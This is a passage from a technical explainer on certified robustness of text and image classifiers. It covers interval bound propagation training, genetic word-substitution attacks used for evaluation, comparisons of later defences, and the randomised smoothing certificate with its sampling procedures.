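The weight κ (kappa) lies between 0 and 1. Jia et al. used 0.8 on IMDB and 0.5 on SNLI. Gowal et al. and Huang et al. apply κ to the ordinary loss instead, so Huang et al.'s final value of 0.25 corresponds to 0.75 here.

In the two-word example, the original text has a score of 0.6 and an ordinary loss of ln(1 + e^−0.6) ≈ 0.44. The worst-case score is −0.15, so U = ln(1 + e^0.15) ≈ 0.77. With κ = 0.8, the combined loss is about 0.70. Training can lower it by raising the original score or by narrowing the intervals, for example by reducing the weight on coordinates with wide ranges.

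Minimising U lowers an upper bound on the loss for every text in the attack set. Adversarial training minimises the loss only on the worst text that a search has found, and the set may contain a worse one.

The bound U may be far above any loss that an attacker could cause, but training with IBP can adapt a network so that the bounds become tighter. Gowal and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by comparing IBP with a much slower complete verifier. For one of their networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, IBP showed that the error rate under attack was at most 8.21%, and the complete verifier lowered this bound only to 8.05%. The gap was larger for small changes to the photographs in CIFAR-10, where IBP gave 55.88% and the complete verifier 49.98%. IBP remains loose on networks that were not trained with it.

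### Widening the boxes gradually

At the start of training, the full boxes produce such wide intervals that U gives the optimiser little useful guidance. Gowal and colleagues therefore begin with small changes to the input and enlarge them over time. For text, Jia and colleagues shrink each box towards the vector of the original word by a factor ε (epsilon). If v is a coordinate of that vector, the limits become

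v − ε(v − l) and v + ε(u − v)

With ε = 0, the box is a single point and training is ordinary, and with ε = 1, the box has its full size. In the two-word example, the lower limit on the score is 0.225 at ε = 0.5, which is enough for a certificate, but −0.15 at ε = 1, which is not. On IMDB, Jia and colleagues raised ε steadily from 0 to 1 over the first 40 epochs for the CNN and the first 20 for the LSTM. They raised κ from 0 to its final value over the same period, then continued training with both at their maximum.

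Jia et al. tested the schedule by holding one or both quantities at their final values from the start of training. The bag-of-words model in the table averages the word vectors, so it ignores their order.

| Certified accuracy on 1,000 IMDB development reviews | Bag of words | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε and κ both increase | 68.8% | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| ε fixed, κ increases | 46.6% | 67.6% | 43.7% |
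| κ fixed, ε increases | 69.8% | 74.5% | 63.0% |
| both fixed | 66.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that increasing ε slowly is important. They also conclude that increasing κ slowly is slightly worse than leaving it fixed, though their earlier experiments had suggested otherwise. The CNN lost about five points with ε fixed and gained two with κ fixed.

The other two models complicate this conclusion. With ε fixed and κ increasing, both models fell below the 50% that a constant answer would achieve. With ε and κ both fixed, they recovered almost completely, and the LSTM came within a point of its best result. For these two models, the damage seems to come from combining full-sized boxes with a low initial κ. The network may first settle into an ordinary solution with wide intervals that further training doesn't easily change, but Jia et al. don't investigate this. They report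 one number per setting, each with a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points on 1,000 reviews, so the small differences in the table don't mean much.

### What certified training costs

An epoch of certified training took Jia and colleagues two to four times as long as an epoch of ordinary training, depending on the model. The alternatives to interval bounds are slower. Gowal and colleagues timed a small image network at 1.5 seconds per epoch with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP and 8.5 with adversarial training. A certified method with tighter bounds took two minutes.

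The larger drawback is lower accuracy. The certified CNN classified 81% of unaltered IMDB test reviews correctly, compared with 89% for the ordinary one. Jia and colleagues found that the certified CNN was underfitting, meaning that it didn't fit even its training data well. It classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, less than the ordinary CNN achieved on test reviews. Making the network deeper or wider didn't help.

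Jia et al. consider several explanations, including that the large attack set may act like noise in the training data, although a big enough network should still be able to fit the training reviews. Better optimisation or tighter bounds might also help.

Later research on images favours the view that the bounds themselves restrict the network. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for certified training, treats IBP training as strong regularisation, or pressure towards simpler networks. It measures this pressure by how closely a network's IBP bounds match the tightest possible bounds, using a local linear approximation of the network. In one of its settings, networks with higher certified accuracy consistently had looser IBP bounds. But reducing the pressure carelessly could lower certified accuracy, especially when the attacker could make large changes.

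That finding doesn't transfer directly to Jia and colleagues' models. In the image experiments, a separate complete verifier usually issues the final certificates, so a network can be certified even if its IBP bounds are fairly loose. Jia and colleagues certify with IBP alone. Their networks need tight IBP bounds to have any certified accuracy, which leaves less room to relax the pressure toward tight bounds during training.

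Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that the best certified training methods for images still use IBP, and that the resulting networks still generally do far worse on clean data than ordinarily trained ones. Each method has settings like κ that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy, and most papers report only one combination. When Kaulen and colleagues searched the whole range of settings for each method, they often found combinations that beat the published ones on both measures, and recent progress looked smaller than the papers had claimed. The 81% for Jia and colleagues' CNN also comes from one setting, so it is weak evidence of the best accuracy that IBP training could reach.

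### Why long computations are harder

In the ablation table, the LSTM does worse than the CNN under every schedule. Jia and colleagues suggest that this is because the LSTM's computation is longer. Their CNN passes each word through the same few layers however long the review is. An LSTM updates its state once per word, and each update starts from the previous one's intervals, including any excess width. If every update made an interval 5% wider than necessary and nothing counteracted this, the interval after 229 words would be about 70,000 times too wide.

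In practice, training counteracts the loosening of the LSTM's bounds. On the test set, the trained LSTM's certified accuracy is less than two points below its accuracy under attack, so its final bounds can't be very loose. But having to keep the intervals narrow during training probably restricts what the LSTM can learn.

Jia and colleagues tested whether an LSTM trained for certified robustness can retain information over many steps. In their artificial task, the model decides whether the first and last words of a sequence are the same, while the attacker may replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. To solve the task, the model must remember the first word regardless of what follows. The LSTM achieved 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences.

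This shows that IBP training doesn't inherently prevent memory. But the sequences were between 3 and 10 words long, far shorter than a film review. Jia and colleagues also had to use a larger LSTM and train it normally for 50 epochs before introducing the bound, because otherwise training got stuck in poor solutions.

Depth causes a similar problem. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that IBP bounds on BERT were too loose to give any usable result.

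### A convex hull instead of a box

Huang and colleagues limit their attacker to changing at most δ (delta) words. A box is too loose for this attacker because it allows every word to change at once, even when δ is one. They instead represent each permitted text as a single point, by placing its word vectors end to end, and start from the convex hull of these points, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all.

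For a budget of one, the hull's corners are the original text x and the M texts p_1, ..., p_M that differ from it in a single word. For larger budgets, the number of texts grows too quickly to list. Huang and colleagues keep the same M texts but move each one away from the original by a factor of δ:

z_m = x + δ · (p_m − x)

The convex hull of x and these M new points contains every text within the budget. A text with exactly δ changed words equals x plus δ separate differences of the form p_m − x. This sum is the average of the δ corresponding points z_m, and a convex hull contains all averages of its points.

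The certifier then runs the M + 1 corners through the first layer and records the smallest and largest value of each activation. This is valid because an affine function on a convex hull reaches its minimum and maximum at corners, and a monotonic activation function doesn't change which corners those are. From the second layer on, the calculation is ordinary IBP.

On the two-word text with a budget of two, this method gives a lower limit of 0.15. That is enough for a certificate, unlike the −0.15 from the box around the original vectors, but it is below the 0.325 from Jia and colleagues' reordering. At the worst corner, word one has moved in the direction of the most damaging single substitution but twice as far, to (−0.4, −0.1), where there is no word.

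The example also shows that Huang and colleagues' method is better suited to small budgets, and Jia and colleagues' to an attacker who may change every word. Huang and colleagues' hull assumes that the attacker can make the most damaging change δ times. With a budget of one word, it gives 0.375, the exact minimum for that attacker. With a budget of a hundred words in a long review, it would multiply the worst single change by a hundred, whereas Jia and colleagues' boxes count only the worst substitution at each position.

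Huang and colleagues also used different models. Their CNNs had a single convolutional layer and fixed pretrained word vectors, and they warn that the bounds will probably loosen in deeper networks. They also trained character-level models, for which the attacker makes typing errors by replacing characters with adjacent ones on an American keyboard. The attacker may change each character only once.

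Because the budgets were small, Huang and colleagues could check every variant of every test example and compute robust accuracy exactly, which Jia and colleagues couldn't do on IMDB. In each cell of the table, the first number is accuracy under HotFlip, a heuristic attack, and the second is exact robust accuracy.

| Training | SST words, up to 3 changes | SST characters, up to 3 changes | AG News characters, up to 2 changes |
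|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3% / 69.8% | 36.5% / 10.3% | 75.4% / 65.1% |
| Data augmentation | 72.7% / 71.6% | 37.8% / 13.7% | 77.5% / 72.0% |
| Adversarial | 76.8% / 74.6% | 74.9% / 25.8% | 85.5% / 81.6% |
| Certified (IBP) | 77.2% / 76.5% | 73.1% / 73.1% | 87.1% / 87.1% |

The SST character model with adversarial training is the clearest example of how attack accuracy can overstate robustness. Its accuracy under the HotFlip attack was 74.9%, slightly better than the certified model's, but its true robust accuracy was 25.8%. HotFlip had missed errors on almost half of the test sentences. For example, it failed on "you've seen them a million times", but an exhaustive check of the sentence's 2,951 variants with up to three typing errors found that changing "seen" to "sern" reversed the prediction.

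For word substitutions, the case for certified training is much weaker. The certified model had 1.9 points higher robust accuracy than the adversarially trained model (about 35 of the 1,821 test sentences), but 3.3 points lower clean accuracy. These attack sets are small, so a heuristic search during training covers them fairly well, and anyone who needs a guarantee can check all the variants afterwards.

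## Measuring robust accuracy from above and below

Jia and colleagues can't check every variant of an IMDB review, as Huang and colleagues did with their smaller attack sets, so they compute an upper and a lower bound on robust accuracy instead. The evaluation has four steps, all on the same test examples and with the same substitution sets:

1. Classify the unaltered examples to get the clean accuracy.
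2. Attack every example to get the attack accuracy, which is the upper bound.
3. Compute interval bounds for every example to get the certified accuracy, which is the lower bound.
4. Subtract the lower bound from the upper bound. The gap is the share of examples with neither a known error nor a proof.

Comparing the results of the two steps can also reveal errors. If the attack succeeds on a certified example, either the code has a bug or the two steps used different substitution sets.

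### How the genetic attack searches

For step 2, Jia and colleagues use the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues, restricted to the fixed substitution sets. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, combines the better ones and makes small random changes to the results. Here the candidates are altered versions of one text:

1. Create 60 variants of the original text, each with one changed word. The attack picks the word at random, favouring words with many neighbours, and inserts the replacement that most raises the probability of the wrong class.
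2. Run the model on all 60 variants. A variant's fitness is the probability that the model gives to the wrong class. If the fittest variant gets the wrong label, the attack has succeeded and stops.
3. Otherwise, copy the fittest variant unchanged into the next generation.
4. Create 59 more variants. For each one, draw two parents, with fitter variants more likely to be drawn. At each position, take the word from one parent or the other with equal probability, then change one more word as in step 1.
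5. Return to step 2. If 40 rounds produce no error, the attack has failed, and the example counts as correctly classified under attack.

Step 4 can combine useful changes from different variants. Suppose one parent is "This boring film wastes a gifted cast" and the other is "This dull movie squanders a talented cast". Their child might be "This boring movie squanders a talented cast", which has three changes, although neither parent had all three.

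Alzantot and colleagues showed that their attack works better with a population of modified texts than in a simpler version that repeatedly changes a single copy. On an LSTM trained on IMDB, the full attack succeeded on 97% of reviews, compared with 52% for the simpler version. They tested only correctly classified reviews, cut to 100 words, whereas attack accuracy counts all examples, including those the model gets wrong without an attack. Their LSTM had a clean accuracy of 90%, so a success rate of 97% corresponds to an attack accuracy of about 2.7% (0.90 × 0.03).

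Alzantot and colleagues ran the search for 20 rounds, and Jia and colleagues ran it for 40. Even so, with at most eight replacements to try for each change, a full run scores only about 20,000 variants of a review. The attack also uses only the model's output probabilities, so an attacker who knows the network's parameters might find errors that it misses.

### The data-augmentation baseline

Jia and colleagues compare certified training with ordinary training and with data augmentation. To augment the data, they draw four random variants of each training text from its attack set, give them the original label and train on all five texts in the ordinary way.

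Random variants rarely contain the most harmful word combinations. Suppose a model fails only when ten positions each contain one particular word out of nine options. A random variant has about a one in 3.5 billion (1/9^10) chance of containing that combination.

Adversarial training would target such combinations, but Jia and colleagues left it out because running a search at every training step would have been too slow. Alzantot and colleagues had tried a faster version, in which they generated 1,000 adversarial examples once, added them to the training data and trained a new model. The new model classified nearly all of those examples correctly but was no more robust on the test set.

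### Results on IMDB and SNLI

Jia and colleagues tested three models on 1,000 random IMDB test reviews and two models on all 9,824 SNLI test examples. The SNLI attention model compares the words of the two sentences before classifying the pair. Each cell of the table lists attack accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Model | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
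| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6% / 0.8% | 34.6% / 3.5% | 70.5% / 68.9% |
| IMDB, CNN | 7.9% / 0.1% | 35.2% / 0.3% | 75.0% / 74.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 6.9% / 0.0% | 33.0% / 0.0% | 64.7% / 63.0% |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5% / 2.3% | 68.5% / 7.7% | 75.0% / 72.7% |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3% / 1.4% | 70.8% / 1.4% | 73.7% / 72.4% |

In every row, the lower bound for certified training is above the upper bound for data augmentation. The certified models are therefore more robust on these test examples, and no better attack or tighter bound could reverse that ranking. Comparing two attack accuracies can't establish this, because a stronger attack might lower one model's accuracy more than the other's.

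The margin is much smaller on SNLI. For the attention model, it is 1.6 points (72.4% against 70.8%), compared with 39 points for the CNN on IMDB. SNLI hypotheses are short, so they have far fewer variants, and four random variants cover a larger share of them.

The bounds apply to the examples tested. For the certified CNN, robust accuracy on the 1,000 IMDB reviews is between 74.2% and 75.0%, but a different random sample of 1,000 could easily give numbers two or three points higher or lower. This sampling error is larger than the gap between the bounds.

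### What the gap reveals

The certified CNN's gap is 0.8 points, or eight reviews. No attack within the attack set could reduce its accuracy below 74.2%, and no certifier could prove more than 75.0%, so improving either method would gain little on this model.

The augmented CNN's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%, a gap of 349 reviews. Either loose bounds or a weak attack could produce this gap.

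Both explanations are plausible. Interval bounds are loose on networks that were not trained with them, and HotFlip, a different heuristic attack, missed many errors on Huang and colleagues' augmented character model.

The genetic attack may miss more errors on the augmented CNN than on the certified CNN, where the gap is narrow. As described below, the certified CNN's errors usually require changing only a couple of words, which makes them easier to find. Narrowing the range for the augmented model would require a stronger attack, which could lower the upper bound, or a tighter certifier, which could raise the lower bound.

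A model can also have a narrow gap without being robust. The ordinary CNN's gap is only 7.8 points because the attack succeeded on nearly every review.

### The price in clean accuracy

Certified training lowered the CNN's clean accuracy on IMDB from 89% to 81% and the bag-of-words model's on SNLI from 83% to 79%. Whether this loss is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. On IMDB, the genetic attack lowers the certified CNN's accuracy by about 6 points and the ordinary CNN's by about 81. If an attacker altered a random share of the reviews in this way, the certified CNN would classify more reviews correctly overall once that share exceeded about 11%.

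Jia and colleagues also varied the strength of each method on 1,000 development reviews. For data augmentation, they tried between 1 and 64 random variants per training text. For certified training, they tried values of κ, the weight on the worst-case loss, between 0.01 and 1. More augmentation helped somewhat but never brought attack accuracy close to that of certified training. They compared attack accuracy because interval bounds would have been unfair to models not trained with them. The augmented models' true robust accuracy may be lower than their attack accuracy.

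### Five seconds against three hours

Jia et al. (2019) tested only 1,000 of the 25,000 IMDB test reviews because the genetic attack was slow. The attack took over three hours on those reviews, while the certifier took five seconds. At the same speeds, the attack would take more than three days on the whole test set, and the certifier would take about two minutes.

Certifying reviews first could reduce the number that need to be attacked. No attack can succeed on a review that has a certificate, and reviews the model already gets wrong don't need to be attacked. With 81% clean accuracy and 74.2% certified accuracy, only about 68 of the 1,000 reviews would remain. Certifying first wouldn't help with the augmented models, which have almost no certificates.

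### Which errors remain after certified training

Jia and colleagues examined the development reviews that each CNN classified correctly before the attack but incorrectly after it. For the certified CNN, these were mostly reviews it had originally classified with low confidence. It had given the correct class a probability above 70% for only 14% of these reviews, compared with 92% for the ordinary CNN and 87% for the augmented one.

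The attack caused some errors in the ordinary and augmented CNNs by substituting a couple of words, but many others required a long series of substitutions. Certified training nearly eliminated the errors that required many substitutions, so when the attack succeeded against the certified CNN, it had almost always changed only a couple of words.

The two findings may share an explanation. If each substitution can shift the score only slightly, only reviews with scores already near the boundary between the classes are vulnerable, and one or two changes are enough to flip the prediction. Changing more words adds little, because certified training penalises the total shift that all permitted substitutions could cause together. Jia and colleagues call the pattern surprising and don't offer this explanation, but it is consistent with the loss they minimise.

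### Which published figures to cite

Sources differ on the baseline figures in Jia et al. (2019) for accuracy under attack on IMDB. The abstract on the paper's ACL Anthology page gives 12% for ordinary training and 41% for data augmentation, while the preprint gives 8% and 35%.

The published paper's abstract gives 8% and 35%, as the preprint does, and the results tables contain the same numbers in both versions. Only the abstract on the web page differs. The page gives no reason for the difference, but its text may come from an earlier draft.

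The figures to cite are therefore 8% and 35%, or the more precise 7.9% and 35.2% given for the CNN in the results table. The 41% accuracy in the published paper is for an ordinarily trained model on SNLI.

### What later defence papers kept

Many later defences were empirical. Researchers often tested them on the same datasets and substitution sets, but without the lower bound.

In *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) made adversarial training fast enough for text. Their method, ASCC (Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination), searches for the most harmful weighted average of the word vectors in each substitution set. The weights are continuous, so the search can follow the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, instead of trying out words. A penalty favours averages dominated by one word, because other mixtures may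 not resemble any real substitution. Training a CNN this way on IMDB took about 1.5 hours on one GPU.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, also mix word vectors, but start from random weights. During training, their method, DNE, mixes each word's vector with those of its synonyms and its synonyms' synonyms, then adjusts the weights to make the mixture more harmful. At test time, it combines the predictions for 16 random mixtures. The work appeared at a conference in 2021 as *Defense against Synonym Substitution-based Adversarial Attacks via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*.

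| | Test examples | Attacks | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 1,000 IMDB, 9,824 SNLI | genetic, with language-model filter | yes |
| Dong and colleagues | 1,000 IMDB, 9,824 SNLI | genetic, with filter; PWWS, without filter | no |
| Zhou and colleagues | 1,000 each from IMDB, AG News and SNLI | genetic, with and without filter; PWWS | no |

Both papers kept the genetic search and added PWWS (Probability Weighted Word Saliency), a greedy attack that Ren and colleagues published in 2019. PWWS ranks words by how much each matters to the prediction and how much its best replacement would change the prediction, then replaces them in that order. It never combines variants, so it needs far fewer runs of the model than the genetic search.

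On IMDB, CNNs trained with ASCC and DNE had accuracies of 78.2% and 81.2%, respectively, under the filtered genetic attack. Both papers list 75.0% for certified training, matching Jia and colleagues' table. The 78.2% and 81.2% figures are only upper bounds on robust accuracy, whereas the certified CNN has a proven lower bound of 74.2%. The new models may be more robust, or they may have errors that these attacks missed. The gain in clean accuracy is more certain. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, DNE's CNN classified 87.9% of unaltered reviews correctly, compared with 79.6% for the certified CNN.

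Zhou and colleagues also tested the adversarial training that Jia and colleagues had considered too slow. Their adversarially trained CNN had 87.0% clean accuracy and 76.0% accuracy under the filtered attack, slightly better than certified training on both measures. With an LSTM, however, adversarial training reached only 56.6% under that attack, compared with 64.7% for certified training. Certified training therefore doesn't always have the best attack accuracy, despite its large lead over data augmentation in Jia and colleagues' results.

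### How much depends on the attack

The certified CNN's certified accuracy of 74.2% applies only to substitution sets filtered by the language model, so attacks that use other substitutions can push accuracy lower without disproving the certificate. Dong and colleagues measured 69.5% under PWWS, and Zhou and colleagues measured 70.9% under the genetic attack without the filter. Zhou and colleagues report that the filter removes 65% of the candidate replacements on average, so an attacker without it has many more words to choose from.

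An attack with more substitutions to choose from doesn't always find more errors. Dong and colleagues tested a CNN trained with a different form of adversarial training, which uses gradients to estimate the most harmful substitution. Its accuracy was 74.1% under PWWS but 51.2% under the genetic attack, even though PWWS could use every replacement available to the genetic attack and others too. Running only PWWS would have overestimated the model's robust accuracy by at least 22.9 points.

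The choice of attack can reverse the ranking of two defences. Zhou and colleagues compared DNE with a simpler defence that replaces words with random synonyms and combines the predictions. With BERT on SNLI, the simpler defence was more accurate under PWWS (72.7% against 71.7%), but under the unfiltered genetic attack its accuracy was only 27.0%, compared with 61.6% for DNE.

"Genetic attack" can also mean different things in different papers. *TextAttack* runs the original version, with its 20 rounds and its 20% limit on changed words. It also has a separate recipe for Jia and colleagues' version, but that recipe's code imports a limit on the number of changed words, which their attacker doesn't have. Accuracy under either recipe is comparable with the 75.0% only if the number of rounds, the word limit and the filter all match.

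One reason for leaving out the lower bound is that interval bounds depend on the network's structure. *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), a benchmark of defences against word substitution, classes interval bound propagation as tied to particular architectures and dependent on a list of synonyms supplied in advance. Zhou and colleagues left the entry for certified training with BERT blank because they didn't know whether the method could be applied to BERT. Dong and colleagues trained BERT with ASCC on IMDB, which raised its accuracy under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2% but lowered its clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%. Without a certifier that works on BERT, there is no lower bound to compare with the 70.2%.

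## Certifying by adding random noise

Randomised smoothing is the second way to certify robustness. It doesn't depend on the network's structure, so it works with models for which interval bounds are unavailable or too loose. Cohen et al. (2019) developed their version for images.

### The smoothed classifier

Start with a trained base classifier f and an input x, which is a list of d numbers. Add to each number an independent random draw from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and record the class that f gives to the noisy copy. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f would give most often if one could repeat this forever:

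g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

N(0, σ²I) denotes Gaussian noise that is independent across coordinates and has variance σ² in each. Let p_A be the probability that f returns its most frequent class under this noise, and p_B the probability that it returns the runner-up. Suppose f labels 80% of the noisy copies of a photograph "cat", 15% "dog" and the rest something else. Then p_A = 0.8, p_B = 0.15, and g returns "cat", whatever f returns for the photograph without noise.

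A small change to the photograph shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly. The new cloud overlaps most of the old one, so the share of "cat" answers can't change much, even if f itself switches abruptly between neighbouring points. If "cat" has a large enough lead, it remains the most common answer.

### The certified radius

The theorem in Cohen and colleagues' paper turns this lead into a distance. For every change δ with length ‖δ‖ < R, the smoothed classifier gives x + δ the same class as x, where

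R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the numbers. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.8) ≈ 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. For the cat photograph, R = (σ/2) · (0.84 + 1.04) ≈ 0.94σ.

The theorem also holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B, which matters in practice because nobody can compute the exact probabilities for a neural network. The theorem applies to any function f, even a random one.

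In the formula, the certified radius grows with σ if p_A is fixed, but more noise makes f err more often, which lowers p_A. The developer therefore has to choose a compromise value of σ, which stays the same for all inputs.

### Why the worst base classifier is a half-space

With only two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A, and the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For a fixed change δ, the proof of this case bounds how far the share of A answers could fall between x and x + δ, given only that the share is at least p_A at x.

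Imagine an opponent who may design f freely. The opponent has to label enough points "A" to cover a share p_A of the old cloud around x, but wants those points to cover as little as possible of the new cloud around x + δ. The best points for this purpose are those where the new cloud is thinnest relative to the old one. At a point z, the ratio of the two densities is

new density / old density = exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) )

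Only the term δ·(z − x) depends on z, and it measures how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The opponent therefore starts with the points furthest in the opposite direction and keeps adding points until they cover p_A of the old cloud. These points form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, here perpendicular to δ. To prove that no other f does worse, Cohen and colleagues adapt the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the best way to tell from one observation which of two distributions produced it.

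The rest is arithmetic in one dimension. Measured along δ, the old cloud is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so the boundary lies at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The centre of the new cloud is closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖. The share of A answers at x + δ is therefore at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

The guaranteed share of A answers is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the radius in the theorem. With p_A = 0.9, for example, the radius is 1.28σ. After a change of length σ, at least 61% of the answers are still A. After a change of length 1.5σ, the share could be as low as 41%, so g might return the other class.

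With more than two classes, the opponent also maximizes the gain of the runner-up, class B, by placing it in a half-space at the far end in the direction of δ. B's share can then rise to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Setting this equal to the lowest possible share of A and solving for ‖δ‖ gives the general formula.

### How tight the radius is

The opponent's half-space is a possible base classifier, so for any change longer than R, there is an f with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed version changes its prediction. Cohen et al. conclude that no method can certify a larger radius from these two probabilities alone, and they call the guarantee tight in this sense.

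The certified radius may still be far smaller than the true one for a particular f. Cohen and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which f predicts B on a short interval around x and A everywhere else. Just under half of the noisy copies of x fall in the interval, and the share is smaller for any other point. The smoothed classifier g therefore predicts A everywhere, so no change to the input can alter its prediction. But p_A at x is barely above one half, so the certified radius is close to zero. If f is a linear two-class model, however, g is identical to f and the certified radius is the exact distance to the boundary.

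Neural networks fall somewhere in between. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, searching for errors beyond each image's certified radius R. They found one within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%. For the rest, either the classifier is considerably more robust than its certificate guarantees or the attack was too weak to find the nearby errors.

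Two earlier papers had proved guarantees for the same smoothed classifier, with smaller radii. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, used the mathematics of differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect a published statistic. They applied it to limit how much a small change to an image can affect the average output of a noisy network, and trained the first certified classifier for ImageNet. In Cohen and colleagues' notation, their radius is the largest value of

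σβ / √( 2 ln( 1.25(1 + e^β) / (p_A − e^(2β) p_B) ) )

over β between 0 and 1 for which p_A is greater than e^(2β) p_B. Li, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, used Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Their radius is the largest value, over a > 1, of

σ √( −(2/a) ln( 1 − p_A − p_B + 2M ) ), where M = ( ½(p_A^(1−a) + p_B^(1−a)) )^(1/(1−a))

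Working out the three formulas for p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.2 shows the difference:

| Guarantee | Radius |
|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues | 0.24σ |
| Li, Chen and colleagues | 0.67σ |
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.84σ |

It is safer to copy the Rényi formula from the original paper than from the appendix to Cohen et al. (2019), which prints the outer exponent as 1 − a instead of 1/(1 − a). This must be a misprint, because it would let the radius in this example grow without limit.

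### The certification procedure

Cohen and colleagues estimate the probabilities by sampling. Their procedure, CERTIFY, takes the base classifier, σ, an input x, two sample sizes and the failure probability α:

1. Make 100 noisy copies of x, run f on each and count the answers.
2. Take the most frequent class as a guess at g's answer.
3. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many of them f assigns to the guessed class.
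4. Compute a lower limit, p_low, for the true probability of that class. The limit is valid with probability at least 1 − α, and α is 0.001.
5. If p_low is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_low). Otherwise abstain, which means returning neither.

Step 4 sets p_low to the one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower limit. If k of the n copies were assigned the guessed class, then for any true probability of that class below p_low, the chance of k or more such answers is at most α. Cohen and colleagues compute p_low with a function from a standard statistics library. The function returns two-sided intervals, which divide their error equally between the two ends, so Cohen and colleagues pass it 2α.

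Suppose that f gives the guessed class to 99,000 of the 100,000 copies. The observed share is 0.99, the lower limit is about 0.989, and the radius is about 2.29σ. Using the observed share instead of the lower limit would give 2.33σ, but without any guarantee. Lowering the failure probability α to one in a million would reduce the radius only slightly, to about 2.27σ. Cohen and colleagues likewise found that certified accuracy on ImageNet was not very sensitive to α.

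The procedure needs separate samples for steps 1 and 3 because the class with the highest count in a sample tends to be overrepresented in it. Suppose that f answers "cat" and "dog" equally often, so that any certificate would be false. If the researcher fixes the class in advance, the chance that its lower limit exceeds one half is at most 0.001. If the researcher instead uses the same samples to choose the class and certify it, an unusually high count for either class produces a false certificate, so the chance can be twice as high. Drawing new samples for step 3 removes this bias. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), a paper on perceptual hashes (fingerprints for recognising altered copies of images), still uses one set of samples to select the class and another to bound its probability.

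A wrong guess in step 2 doesn't undermine the guarantee. If "dog" were the most common answer among the 100 samples for the cat photograph, only about 15% of the new answers would be "dog", and the procedure would abstain. Cohen and colleagues can keep the first sample small because most of f's answers tend to be the same class.

Step 5 replaces p_B with 1 − p_low, as if all other answers went to a single runner-up. This is exact with two classes, and Cohen and colleagues observed that it is usually close with more than two. But it rules out a certificate whenever p_A is one half or less. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that a method that also estimates p_B can certify such inputs. If p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.1, the theorem gives a radius of 0.51σ, while CERTIFY abstains. The loss is greater at high noise levels, where the answers spread over more classes.

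### Prediction without a radius

A user who needs only g's answer can get it with far fewer samples. PREDICT, the second procedure, works as follows:

1. Make n noisy copies of x, run f on each and find the two most frequent classes.
2. Test whether the split between these two classes could come from a fair coin.
3. If the p-value of this test is at most α, return the more frequent class. Otherwise abstain.

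If the classifier labels 60 of 100 copies "cat" and 20 "dog", the p-value is about 0.00001 and the procedure returns "cat". If the counts are 50 and 35, the p-value is about 0.13 and the procedure abstains. The chance that the procedure returns a class other than g's answer is at most α.

On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds. The procedure gave the correct class for 65% of the images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, a prediction took 15 seconds, accuracy rose to 69% and abstentions fell to 1%. Most of the abstentions with 100 copies were on images that g misclassified.

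Attackers can exploit the abstentions with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius. Such a change can't alter g's answer, but it can bring the top two classes so close together that PREDICT abstains most of the time. The certificate rules out a wrong answer but does not ensure that the user gets an answer. Cohen and colleagues suggest that one could prove a variant of the theorem in which the top class keeps a minimum lead throughout the radius.

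### The sample size limits the radius

Even if all n copies get the same class, the lower limit p_low does not reach 1. It is α^(1/n), because a class with that probability would win all n draws with probability α. The largest radius that CERTIFY can return is therefore σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). With α = 0.001, the limits are:

| Samples in step 3 | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
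| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

At the bottom of the table, taking ten times as many samples increases the radius by only about half a σ. Cohen et al. write that a radius of 4σ takes about 100,000 samples, but this is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the formula gives about 220,000.

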